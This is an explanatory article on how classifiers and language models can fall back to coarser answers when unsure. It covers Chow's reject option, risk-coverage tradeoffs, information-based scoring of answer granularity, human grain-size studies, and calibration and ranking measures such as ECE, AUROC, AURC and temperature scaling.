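# Falling back to coarser predictions when a model is unsure, and how well its confidence tracks its errors

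## Answering at a coarser level instead of guessing or staying silent

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a medical scan, to one of a fixed list of categories. Most classifiers today learn from labelled examples and return an answer for every input, however weak the evidence. Since the 1950s, engineers have also built systems that can decline to answer. A later approach, called fallback, took shape in image recognition in the early 2010s. The system gives a coarser, or less specific, answer when it is unsure, such as "dog" when it cannot settle on "husky". The coarser answer carries less information because it is true in more possible cases.

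*Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that sorts brain tumours on MRI scans into types, some benign and some malignant. On one hypothetical scan, it gives a probability of 0.33 to each of three malignant types. If it has to name a type, it will be wrong about two times in three. If it abstains whenever its highest probability is below, say, 0.9, the doctor learns nothing from it. Yet the three probabilities add up to a 99% chance that the tumour is malignant. The answer "malignant" is less specific than the doctor would like, but it is enough to begin urgent treatment. The example assumes that the classifier is calibrated, meaning that tumour types given a probability of 0.33 are correct about a third of the time.

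### From class probabilities to a hierarchy

A neural network classifier first computes a raw score for each class. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive probabilities that sum to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the probability of class k is exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j), where z_k is the raw score of class k and the sum runs over all classes. For example, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and the system often uses that probability as the confidence score when deciding whether to answer. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis on when models should abstain, lists this "softmax response" as the traditional baseline, since it needs no extra computation. The probabilities sum to 1 whatever the input is, so a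 tumour classifier given a photograph of a teapot would still return a full set of tumour probabilities.

Those probabilities cover only the most specific classes. To give a probability for "malignant", the system also needs a class hierarchy, a tree of categories whose leaves are the specific classes and whose root covers all of them. The leaves are mutually exclusive, and each category above them is the union of the leaves beneath it. Many hierarchies already exist, such as the biological taxonomy of species, genera and families. ImageNet, a large photograph collection used in much research on image classifiers, follows WordNet, a dictionary database that links each noun to broader ones. *Hedging Your Bets*, by Deng, Krause and colleagues, brought the idea to large-scale image recognition and allows a slightly looser structure in which a category can have more than one parent.

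Under hierarchical correctness, a prediction is right if it is the true leaf or any of its ancestors, and wrong otherwise. For a photograph of a Labrador, "Labrador", "dog", "canine", "mammal" and "animal" are all right. In an example from Goren and colleagues, their classifier wrongly labelled an image "golden retriever" with a confidence of 0.29. Any confidence threshold above 0.29 moves the answer up the tree to a category that is true of the animal, which makes the answer right without changing the underlying probabilities.

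Deng and colleagues point out that a system could call every object an "entity" and never be wrong. Any sensible scheme therefore has to reward specific answers as well as correct ones.

The probability of a broader category follows from those of its leaves. Because the leaves exclude one another, their probabilities add up:

p(v | x) = Σ p(y | x), summed over all leaves y beneath category v, for input x.

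A category's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the classes beneath it, so 0.33 + 0.33 + 0.33 gives 0.99 for "malignant". A parent can therefore never be less probable than its child, and the root always has probability 1, so at least the root will pass any threshold. This also means that simply picking the category with the highest probability doesn't work as a way to choose a level. Deng and colleagues tested a version of this with a separate classifier for every category except the root. They called it fundamentally flawed because something can't be more likely to be a dog than an animal, so with accurate confidences the choice would always be a category just below the root.

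Pathologists already use the summing rule on real tumours. *Practical implementation of DNA methylation and copy-number-based CNS tumor diagnostics* (Capper, Stichel and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier at Heidelberg that identifies tumours of the brain and spinal cord from chemical marks on their DNA. It scores 91 classes, 82 of them tumour types, and the scores sum to 1. The team accepts a classification only at 0.9 or above. The developers grouped some closely related classes into eight families of two to six classes each, and a family's score is the sum of its members' scores. In their worked example, a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, scores 0.6 for one subtype and 0.2, 0.07, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01 for five others. No subtype reaches 0.9, but the family total is 0.93, so pathologists can report the family. In a later study of childhood tumours, *Use of DNA Methylation Profiling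 as a Molecular Classification Tool*, a newer version of the classifier assigned 135 of 163 samples (82.8%) to a family at the same threshold, after the researchers had set aside 19 samples classified as control tissue.

### The reject option, risk and coverage

The option of giving no answer is much older than fallback. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, was working on machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Worn print and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, and Chow considered undetected errors the most serious danger. He assigned a loss to each outcome, highest for an error, lower for a rejection and lowest for a correct reading, and derived the decision rule that minimizes the expected loss. In a second paper, published in 1970, he worked out the tradeoff between errors and rejections. Agrawala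 (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

Let a correct answer have a loss of 0, an error a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of t, and let m be the probability of the most probable class. Answering has an expected loss of 1 − m, the chance of being wrong, while rejecting has a loss of t. The system should therefore answer when m is at least 1 − t and reject otherwise. If sending a character to a clerk is a tenth as bad as an undetected error, t is 0.1 and the confidence threshold is 0.9.

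Two results in Chow's 1970 paper are relevant to fallback. First, every answer that passes the threshold has at most a probability t of being wrong, so t also caps the share of wrong answers among those given. Second, answers right at the threshold have a probability t of being wrong, and these are the ones a slightly stricter rule would reject. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, where t is 0.1, about nine in ten of the additional answers rejected would have been right. Chow observed that rejection always loses some answers that would have been correct, and that removing the last few errors generally requires excessive rejection.

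Researchers now call this arrangement selective prediction. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model paired with a selection function. The system gives the model's answer if the confidence score reaches the threshold, and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The invented figures below are for a classifier that labels 80 of 100 images correctly.

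| Confidence threshold | Answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 10 | 5 | 85% | 11.8% |
| 0.8 | 60 | 3 | 23 | 60% | 5% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 40% | 2.5% |

The first step removes ten errors by withholding 15 answers, while the last removes only two more by withholding another 20. Plotting risk against coverage as the threshold changes gives the risk-coverage curve, the standard way to show how well a system abstains.

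*Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) reports on SpeciesNet, a Google model that identifies animals in photographs from motion-triggered cameras. The model names the species 83% of the time, and 94.5% of those answers are correct, so its species-level coverage is 83% and its risk is 5.5%.

Fallback can provide a broader label for inputs that such a system would otherwise leave unanswered. Wildlife Insights, the online platform where SpeciesNet began, once showed "No CV Results" (CV for computer vision) whenever the confidence in a species was below 65%. Wildlife Insights (2020) announced that the platform would instead move up the taxonomy to a level where the summed confidence exceeded 65%, going as far as the class, such as mammals or birds. Empty results fell by up to 40%, but the announcement does not say how often the broader labels were correct. *Deep learning-based hierarchical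 insect classification using camera trap imagery* (2026) reports a smaller effect for a classifier with five levels. Almost 6% of some 74,000 samples missed the threshold of 0.6 at the second-broadest level and would have had no valid prediction there without fallback.

When answers vary in detail, counting answered inputs measures coverage poorly, because "animal" counts as much as "Labrador". Goren and colleagues instead measure coverage as the share of information kept, from 1 at a leaf to 0 at the root. One large ImageNet classifier in their tests had a risk of 13% when it always answered with a leaf. Falling back to coarser answers at a threshold of 0.77 reduced the risk to 4% and kept 80% of the information.

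### Abstentions, candidate lists and the word "probably"

Abstention is the extreme case of fallback, since answering with the root of the hierarchy gives no information about which class the input belongs to. If a hierarchy has only a root and leaves, fallback is the same as the cheque reader's choice between naming a character and rejecting it. Fallback improves on that choice only through intermediate levels, so it helps little when those levels mean little to users.

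A system can also list candidates, such as "type A, type B or type C". Like a coarser answer, such a list makes a weaker claim than any single name on it, but the list is often more informative than the coarser answer. If the malignant branch holds ten types, "A, B or C" has the same 0.99 probability as "malignant" in the tumour example and rules out seven more types. Lists also help when the classifier confuses distant branches. If it gave 0.5 to one malignant type and 0.49 to a benign one, a two-item list would name both, while the lowest category covering both is "tumour", which the doctor already knew. Deng and colleagues place their method within class-selective rejection, a broader family in which a classifier may output any set of classes, whereas a hierarchy permits only sets that match one of its categories.

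A coarser answer from a hierarchy has a name, unlike a list of possible classes. "Malignant" means something to the person who has to act on it, and it is one word whether it covers three types or thirty. Lists quickly become less useful as they grow, and Rabanser notes that a practitioner can set a maximum length and treat anything longer as an abstention. Conformal methods, which use held-out labelled examples to set a threshold with a stated error rate, commonly produce such lists.

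Hedging words express uncertainty without making the claim less specific. If a system answers "probably a husky" and the animal is a malamute, it has still named the wrong breed, whereas "dog" would have been true. The hedge can still be useful to a reader who knows how to weigh it, and a system can combine it with a coarser answer. The Heidelberg classifier comes close to doing this. Its report on the glioblastoma gives the family with a score of 0.93 and the most likely subtype with a score of 0.6.

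### Choosing the level and trusting the number

A system that can answer at several levels of detail needs a way to choose among them. The deployed systems above use thresholds of 0.9, 0.65 and 0.6, some better justified than others. Capper and colleagues settled on 0.9 because it lay between 0.84, which gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity on their reference tumours, and 0.96, which gave the highest specificity. They say their 0.5 cut-off for naming a subtype was arbitrary. Chow's rule determines when to answer and when to abstain, but it does not by itself extend to a tree with many levels. Extending it requires deciding how much worse the answer "mammal" is than "dog", and how much better it is than no answer. The same problem arises when a language model gives the year of an event instead of the full date, and it is harder there because no fixed tree lists the possible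 answers.

The choice is only as reliable as the model's confidence. Chow's derivation uses the true probability of each class given the input. Sarkar and colleagues similarly say that the largest class probability is the optimal score for selective prediction when the classifier's probabilities are calibrated. A trained classifier supplies only estimates, and the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate for confidence scores estimated from data. Chow showed that with true probabilities, an engineer can calculate the error rate from the rejection rates alone, without checking any answers. If the probabilities are wrong, the same calculation can give a reassuringly low figure even when the model makes many errors.

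Falling back to a broader category does not correct bad probabilities, because the category's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the specific classes within it, including their errors. If a classifier has learned to mistake a certain benign growth for cancer, it may assign 33% to each of three kinds of cancer, fall back to "malignant" and report 99%. The broader answer is still wrong, and the classifier is three times as confident in it as in any of the specific ones. Language models can fail in the same way. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026), which trains models to match the detail of an answer to how consistently they produce it, cautions that a model may confidently repeat a false association from its training data every time.

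## How much a coarser answer is worth

Accuracy alone cannot show whether a system falls back well, because a system that calls everything an "entity" is never wrong. Researchers therefore also score each answer by how much it narrows down the possibilities. The choice of score can determine whether a model that is 60% sure of a date and 90% sure of the year should give the full date or only the year.

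### Scoring the information in an answer

Deng and colleagues use information gain, the amount by which an answer reduces uncertainty about the true class. If every leaf of the hierarchy is equally likely beforehand, a correct answer at category v gains

log2(all leaves) − log2(leaves under v)

bits, where one bit is enough information to halve the number of possibilities. Their illustration has four leaves: dog, bird, car and boat. "Entity" gains 0 bits, "animal" gains 1 because it rules out the two vehicles, and "dog" gains 2. In an invented hierarchy of 1,024 species, a species name gains 10 bits and the name of a family with 32 species gains 5. The family name is therefore worth half as much as the species name, even though it leaves 32 candidates. A wrong answer earns nothing, however close it was.

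Hierarchical coverage, the share of information kept that Goren and colleagues report, puts the same quantity on a scale from 0 to 1:

coverage of v = 1 − log(leaves under v) / log(all leaves).

For the family of 32 species this is 1 − 5/10, or 0.5. Coverage differs from information gain in how it handles errors. Deng and colleagues count only the information in correct answers, while Goren and colleagues count every answer and record the errors separately as risk. A wrong species name therefore still has a coverage of 1, so coverage means little without the risk beside it.

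Both scores require a list of leaves to count, which most questions put to a language model lack. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) instead gives each question a list of correct answers, ordered from finest to coarsest. For Fiona Lewis's birthplace, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. An answer that matches item i scores exp(−λ(i − 1)), and an answer that matches nothing scores 0. Whoever runs the evaluation chooses λ, and a lower value gives coarser answers more credit. If λ is 0.5, the town scores 1, the county 0.61 and the country 0.37.

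### A worked example with dates

*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* applies information gain to dates and adds a cost for errors. Uncertainty here is the length of time that an answer leaves open. The calculation starts from a window of 1,000 years and treats a single day as the finest level. A correct answer that leaves open w years earns

G = log(1,000 / w) / log(1,000 × 365).

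A correct full date scores 1, and a correct year scores log 1,000 / log 365,000, or about 0.54. A wrong answer scores −1 at any level, because it may mislead the user, and giving no answer scores 0. If an answer has probability p of being right and scores G when it is, its expected utility is pG − (1 − p), or p(1 + G) − 1.

The table applies this formula to a model estimating when someone was born. The probabilities are invented, and the example assumes they are accurate.

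| Answer | Credit if right (G) | Probability of being right | Expected utility, error = −1 | Expected utility, error = 0 | Probability needed to beat silence, error = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full date | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Month and year | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Year | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Decade | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Century | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.85 |

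With the penalty, the model should give the year. Without it, the model should give the full date, which will be wrong four times in ten. With the penalty, the full date is the better choice only when 2 × p(date) exceeds 1.54 × p(year), so its chance of being right must be more than about 0.77 of the year's. Here the ratio is 0.60/0.90, or 0.67. The required ratio drops to 0.54 with no penalty and rises to 0.96 with a penalty of 10. DARTS, the selection algorithm of Deng and colleagues, also moves towards coarser answers by adding a constant to every category's reward.

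The last column implies that a model should give a full date rather than no answer if it is more than 50% sure, but that it needs to be 65% sure to give a year and 85% sure to give a century. The threshold rises because a vaguer correct answer earns less, so a smaller risk of error outweighs it. Wildlife Insights, by contrast, applies the same 65% threshold at every level of the taxonomy.

The penalty can also change which of two systems looks better. Fine-tuning the language model Qwen3.5-9B to adjust its level of detail raised its average score on dates from 0.20 to 0.38 with the penalty, but lowered it from 0.59 to 0.57 without the penalty.

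### When the assumptions fail

Using a 1,000-year window means treating every day in it as equally likely, but the question often makes most of them impossible. A Moon-walking astronaut must have been born in the twentieth century, yet giving that century as the birth date would still score 0.18. If the window is only that century, "twentieth century" scores 0 and the year scores 0.44 instead of 0.54. The full date then needs only 0.72 times the year's probability to be the better choice.

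Counting leaves raises the same problem for classifiers. A ranger whose wildlife camera sees deer nine times in ten learns little from "deer" and a lot from "lynx", but a uniform prior gives the two names equal value. The count also depends on how finely someone divided each branch. If a hierarchy of 1,024 leaves has 128 breeds of dog and eight of cat, "dog" is worth 3 bits and "cat" is worth 7, although a person looking for a lost pet would find them about equally useful.

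Credit that decays with an answer's position in the list doesn't require counting leaves, but it depends on how many levels the list happens to have. About 20% of the questions that Yona and colleagues prepared have two acceptable answers, 60% have three and 15% have four or more. They used a language model to write the coarser answers. For the question of where Marcel Gaumont died, the model listed Paris, Île-de-France and France, drawing the region from its training. Without the region, "France" would have been second instead of third, and its credit with λ at 0.5 would have been 0.61 instead of 0.37.

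None of these scores accounts for what the user needs to know. Suppose a catalogue lists 1,024 mushrooms, of which half are poisonous and eight belong to the genus *Amanita*. The answer "*Amanita*" gains 7 of the possible 10 bits, but the genus includes both the poisonous death cap and the edible Caesar's mushroom. The answer "poisonous" gains only 1 bit, but it is enough for the user to decide not to eat the mushroom. A hierarchy based on biological descent has no category for poisonous mushrooms, so a system using that hierarchy could never fall back to this answer. The brain tumour example works because the tree separates malignant from benign tumours, which is the distinction the doctor needs to know.

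Deng and colleagues allow any non-negative reward in place of information gain, so a developer could give full credit to every category that answers the user's question. Every error would still earn zero, although calling a death cap edible is far worse than calling a Caesar's mushroom poisonous. The date utility also treats all errors as equally bad, and *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* lists the utility's uniform prior and fixed penalty as limitations.

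All the scores also assume that a more specific correct answer is always better. In *From Large Scale Image Categorization to Entry-Level Categories*, Ordonez, Deng and colleagues showed online workers pictures from 500 specific ImageNet categories and asked what they would call what was in them. Eight people named each category, and for 447 of the 500 at least three agreed on a word. They called a cactus wren a "bird" and a Weimaraner a "dog". The researchers then designed a reward that rises with how common a word is on the web and falls with its distance from the specific class, so it can be highest for a label partway up the tree. Labels chosen this way matched people's own words more often than labels from the information-gain method did. But the experiment measured what people call things, and a marine biologist may well want "*Grampus griseus*" where most people would say "dolphin".

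### Credit for being vague

Any score that gives credit for correct coarse answers can also reward a system for avoiding hard questions. Under the date utility, a model that names only the century and is right 99% of the time averages 0.17 per question, while a model that always names the year and is right 75% of the time averages 0.15. The vaguer model scores higher even if it has no information about the people beyond what the questions imply.

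Accuracy does not penalize an answer for being vague. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, reducing every date to its century raised one small model's accuracy from 14% to 87%. The paper also compares answers by a rule that ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Under that rule, generic replies such as "an author" won more often than they lost against every model.

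Yona and colleagues call an answer trivial if someone could give it with the name in the question blanked out, as with "Earth" for a person's birthplace. They checked 124 questions by hand and found trivial answers in 6% of cases. One question asked which music label represents a singer, and its list of accepted answers included "a music label". Exponential credit never reaches zero, so even that reply earns some. Information gain gives the root zero credit, but a category just below the root can be almost as uninformative. A better scoring rule would give credit only for what an answer adds to what the reader already knew from the question.

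### How people trade accuracy for detail

People also choose how precise to be when they estimate a price or recall a date. Psychologists call this level of detail "grain size" and have run experiments to test which grain size listeners prefer and which speakers choose.

In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), the psychologist Ilan Yaniv and the statistician Dean Foster reported three studies in which participants ranked estimates by preference. Their later paper, *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), describes one of the questions. Participants saw two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the true number was 159. About 90% preferred "140–150", although only "50–300" included the true number.

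Every score described above would rank those two estimates in the opposite order, because each counts a near miss as wrong. Yaniv and Foster instead measure error as the distance between the truth and the middle of the interval, divided by the interval's width. The error is 14/10, or 1.4, for the narrow estimate and 16/250, or 0.06, for the wide one. In their model, listeners weigh this error against the width and accept some error to get a usable number.

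Dividing by the width also penalizes a precise miss more than a vague one. In *Judgement, Graininess and Categories*, Yaniv and Foster (1990) give the example of two men who both arrive at 5:15. The one who promised to come at "5:00 pm" seems later than the one who promised to come at "fivish". A fixed penalty of −1 for every error doesn't capture this difference too.

Listeners also treat detail as a sign of knowledge. *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2012) found that consumers had more confidence in the accuracy of estimates given in finer units, such as "365 days" instead of "1 year". The effect disappeared when they doubted that the speaker was cooperative. If readers trust a language model in the same way, an invented full date gives them a wrong day and month and also makes them more likely to believe the answer.

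Speakers also lean towards detail. In one of the 1997 studies, Yaniv and Foster asked 44 University of Chicago students 42 general-knowledge questions and let them choose how fine a scale to answer on, as if a friend had asked in conversation. Only 55% of the intervals they marked contained the truth. Another 43 people were told to give intervals they were 95% sure of, and only 43% of those intervals contained the truth. The median participant would have needed intervals 17 times as wide to reach 95%. The width of an interval was still a good guide to the size of the error, with average correlations between 0.71 and 0.82 across three studies. Someone who named a decade was usually wrong by no more than about two decades.

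Yaniv and Foster suggest that the intervals were narrow because people wanted to be informative. They cite experiments by Bar-Hillel and Neter (1993) in which people guessed from a description that a person belonged to a specific category, such as the physics department, even though "natural sciences" was certain to be at least as accurate. In one of those experiments, the broader guess also had the higher expected payoff.

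Overconfidence probably explains part of the pattern too. In *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) had students at the University of Haifa answer 40 questions twice, once with a narrow interval and once with one about five times as wide. One question asked when Boris Becker last won Wimbledon, to within three years and to within ten. The students then chose which answer they would give as an expert witness before a government committee. In the first experiment, 40 students chose the narrow answer 41% of the time. Their narrow answers were right 32% of the time and their wide ones 75%, while the answers they chose were right 59% of the time. They tended to choose the wide answer when the narrow one was more likely to be wrong. The narrow answer was right for 50% of the questions where they kept it and 21% of those where they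 gave it up.

A second experiment, with 32 students, added confidence ratings. On average, the students rated their narrow answers 45% likely to be right, but only 28% were. For wide answers, their average confidence was 71%, and 65% were right. At the same stated confidence, a wide answer was about 26 percentage points more likely to be right than a narrow one, so a single confidence threshold would have produced different error rates for narrow and wide answers.

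The third experiment paid students for their answers under a scheme similar to the date utility. A wrong answer cost one shekel, a correct wide answer earned one, and a correct narrow answer earned two for half the questions and five for the rest. By the same algebra as for dates, the narrow answer has the higher expected payoff when its probability of being correct is more than 0.67 times the wide answer's at the lower reward, or 0.33 times at the higher. Students gave narrow answers to 19% of the low-reward questions and 29% of the high-reward ones. They earned 14.6 shekels on average, compared with 9.3 for always giving the wide answer and 3.5 for always giving the narrow one.

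Yet the students don't seem to have compared the two probabilities. A rule that gives the narrow answer when confidence in it passes a threshold, and the wide one otherwise, predicted about 90% of their choices. A rule based on the ratio predicted 76%, and the best-fitting ratios were 0.80 and 0.69, well above the ideal values. The students therefore fell back more often than their confidence ratings justified, although this caution may have offset some of their overconfidence in narrow answers.

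These experiments offered only two levels of detail and no way to decline. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that when people can choose any level of detail, they also try to keep their answers at least minimally informative. Respondents who knew little often gave answers more precise than their confidence warranted when the alternative was an answer too broad to be worth giving. If "don't know" was available, they could use it to avoid choosing between an answer they doubted and one that was uninformative.

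## Calibration and ranking of confidence

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often answers at that confidence are right. Ranking is how well confidence places right answers above wrong ones. A system can be good at one and poor at the other. The Haifa students who chose between narrow and wide answers, for example, were overconfident, but their confidence still helped them separate good answers from bad ones.

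Two hypothetical classifiers each label 100 images and get 80 right. Model A has a confidence of 0.8 in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold either keeps all 100 specific answers or coarsens all 100, so its confidence doesn't help find the 20 errors. Model B has a confidence of 0.99 in its 80 right answers and 0.97 in its 20 wrong ones. Its average confidence is 0.986, about 0.19 above its accuracy, but a threshold of 0.98 coarsens exactly the 20 errors.

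Model B's ranking is useful only with a suitable threshold. If a rejection is a tenth as bad as an error, Chow's rule sets the threshold at 0.9. Model B would then give all 100 answers, and 20% of them would be wrong, whereas a calibrated model's error rate would be at most 10%. A developer with labelled test images could find a better threshold by trial. Ranking therefore limits how good the tradeoff between risk and coverage can be, while calibration determines whether a threshold set by Chow's rule alone will give the expected error rate.

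### Four measures

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level t, answers given with confidence t are right with probability t. Few answers share exactly the same confidence, so researchers usually sort them into bins and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

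Here n is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, acc_b is the share of those in bin b that are right, and conf_b is their average confidence. With 15 bins of equal width, a common choice, Model A has an ECE of 0 and Model B has an ECE of 0.186.

ECE depends on the choice of bins. With 100 bins, Model B's two confidence levels fall into separate bins and its ECE rises to 0.202. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel within a bin. Suppose half of a model's answers have a confidence of 0.94 and are all correct, while the other half have a confidence of 0.98 and are correct 92% of the time. If all the answers fall into one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.96 and the ECE is 0, but if the two halves fall into separate bins, the ECE is 0.06. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) add in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*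 that binning makes the measure sensitive to small test sets.

The Brier score needs no bins. For the answer the model chose, it is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (s_i − c_i)²

where s_i is the confidence in answer i, and c_i is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A fuller version adds up the squared errors for every class. The score combines accuracy, calibration and ranking in one number, so a good value may come from accuracy alone.

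AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(s_right > s_wrong) + ½ P(s_right = s_wrong)

An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence separates correct predictions from incorrect ones no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. Psychologists have long used an equivalent measure to study how well people judge their own knowledge. AUROC doesn't measure accuracy, or whether predictions made with 0.9 confidence are correct about 90% of the time.

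The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage. To compute it, sort the answers from most to least confident and average the error rate among the first k:

AURC = (1/n) × Σ (wrong answers among the k most confident) / k, for k = 1 to n.

| Measure | Better when | Model A (0.8 on every answer) | Model B (0.99 if right, 0.97 if wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
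| ECE, 15 bins | lower | 0 | 0.186 |
| Brier score | lower | 0.160 | 0.188 |
| AUROC | higher | 0.5 | 1 |
| AURC | lower | 0.200 | 0.022 |

AURC gives the right result here because the two models are equally accurate. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) gives an example in which the less accurate model ranks its predictions better. One stock-market model is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.95. Another is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. An investor who follows only the second model's predictions made with confidence 0.6 never makes a mistake. By the formulas above, the first model still has the better ECE (0 against 0.4), Brier score (0.05 against 0.16) and AURC (0.05 against 0.23), and only AUROC favours the second.

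### Objections to the area under the risk-coverage curve

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives too much weight to the most confident errors. An error in first place makes the risk 100% when the system gives one answer, 50% when it gives two and 33% when it gives three. An error near the end of the list barely changes the average. As a result, a system that is less accurate and also ranks its answers less well can have a better AURC, as in this invented comparison of two systems that each give 20 answers:

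| Places of the errors, most confident first | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 19, 20 | 85% | 0.67 | 0.188 | 0.054 |
| 7, 11, 14, 17 | 80% | 0.61 | 0.123 | 0.083 |

The single error in first place accounts for 0.18 of the 0.188. The last column is the replacement that Traub and colleagues propose, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. It divides the number of wrong answers given by all inputs instead of by the inputs answered, so moving an error down one place always has the same effect. With accuracy a, it equals

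AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)².

The problem also arises with real classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Traub and colleagues compared two systems, one of which had higher accuracy and better ranking. The other scored better on AURC because the first made a few confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. Across six datasets and 13 ways of scoring confidence, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the datasets.

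Both areas average over thresholds that a user may never choose. In the audit by Galil and colleagues, the classifier EfficientNet-V2-XL had higher accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM. But its accuracy on the answers it gave did not reach 95% at any coverage, while ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at every coverage below half. A hospital that needs 95% accuracy should compare the coverage each system offers at that accuracy.

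### Temperature scaling

If a classifier's confidence is generally too high or too low, a developer can often correct it without retraining. The most widely used method is temperature scaling, which adjusts the raw scores before softmax turns them into probabilities:

1. Collect labelled examples that the classifier did not train on, and record its raw scores z for each.
2. Divide every raw score by the same positive number T, the temperature, and apply softmax. The probability of class k becomes exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T).
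3. Choose the T that minimizes the average of −log(probability given to the true class) over these examples.
4. Use that T for every later input.

Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of T = 1. At T = 2 they give 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and at T = 0.5 they give 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. The class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

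If Model B has only two classes, the best temperature is about 2.6, which lowers its confidence to 0.85 for right answers and 0.79 for wrong ones. The gap between average confidence and accuracy shrinks from 0.19 to 0.04. The model is still not calibrated, because every answer with a confidence of 0.79 is wrong. A single temperature also cannot fix a model that is overconfident about birds and underconfident about dogs, because it either raises confidence on both or lowers it on both.

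Lowering ECE doesn't guarantee better probabilities overall. In *endoExplain* (2026), an audit of a classifier for colonoscopy images, scaling with a fitted temperature of 0.829 reduced ECE on the test images from 0.0167 to 0.0115 but slightly worsened the Brier score, from 0.0205 to 0.0206. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling sometimes raises ECE, because fitting the temperature (step 3) minimizes a different quantity.

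How far temperature can change the ranking of inputs is less obvious. Some other methods adjust the final confidence with a function that always rises, which leaves the order, and so the whole risk-coverage curve, as it was. Temperature scaling acts on the raw scores instead, and the confidence in the top class is

1 / (1 + Σ r_j^(1/T)), with r_j = exp(z_j − z_top), summed over the other classes.

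With two classes, the sum has only one term, so the order cannot change. With more classes, whether it changes depends on how the remaining probability is spread among the other classes. In Rabanser and Papernot's three-class example, one input has raw scores of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. Their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512 at T = 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at T = 3, so the second input now ranks higher.

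Changes can be much larger with a thousand classes. For one photograph, each of the 999 other classes might have r = 0.001, which gives the top class a confidence of 0.50. For another, one other class might have r = 0.8 and the rest negligible values, which gives a confidence of 0.56. At T = 0.5, the 999 small values become negligible even in total, so confidence for the first photograph rises to 0.999, while confidence for the second rises only to 0.61.

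Rabanser and Papernot argue that temperature scaling rarely swaps the confidence ranking of two inputs, because their confidences cross only at isolated temperatures. In their tests of three networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the risk-coverage tradeoff largely unchanged. However, moving from T = 1 to a fitted temperature swaps every pair of inputs whose confidences cross between those temperatures, and with many classes there may be many such pairs.

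Evidence from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, supports a larger effect for some models. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) rescaled AURC so that 0 means perfect ordering and 1 means random ordering. EfficientNet-V2-XL scored 0.44 before any adjustment, 0.35 after ordinary temperature scaling, and 0.20 when the temperature was chosen to minimize AURC. For VGG16, an older network, no temperature made a noticeable difference. Of 84 classifiers, 58 improved considerably with at least one simple adjustment of the raw scores.

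Cattelan and Silva found that poor ranking went with underconfidence, not overconfidence. They suspect the cause is training with softened labels, such as those that give a little probability to every wrong class. Galil and colleagues saw a similar pattern among 523 ImageNet classifiers. Temperature scaling mostly improved ranking, and the models that improved tended to have fitted temperatures below 1, while those with temperatures above 1 tended to get worse.

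### Why fallback needs more than a calibrated top class

Calibration usually refers to the class with the highest probability. Fallback also uses the summed probabilities of the classes within a broader category, and that sum can be badly wrong even when the top class's probability is perfectly calibrated.

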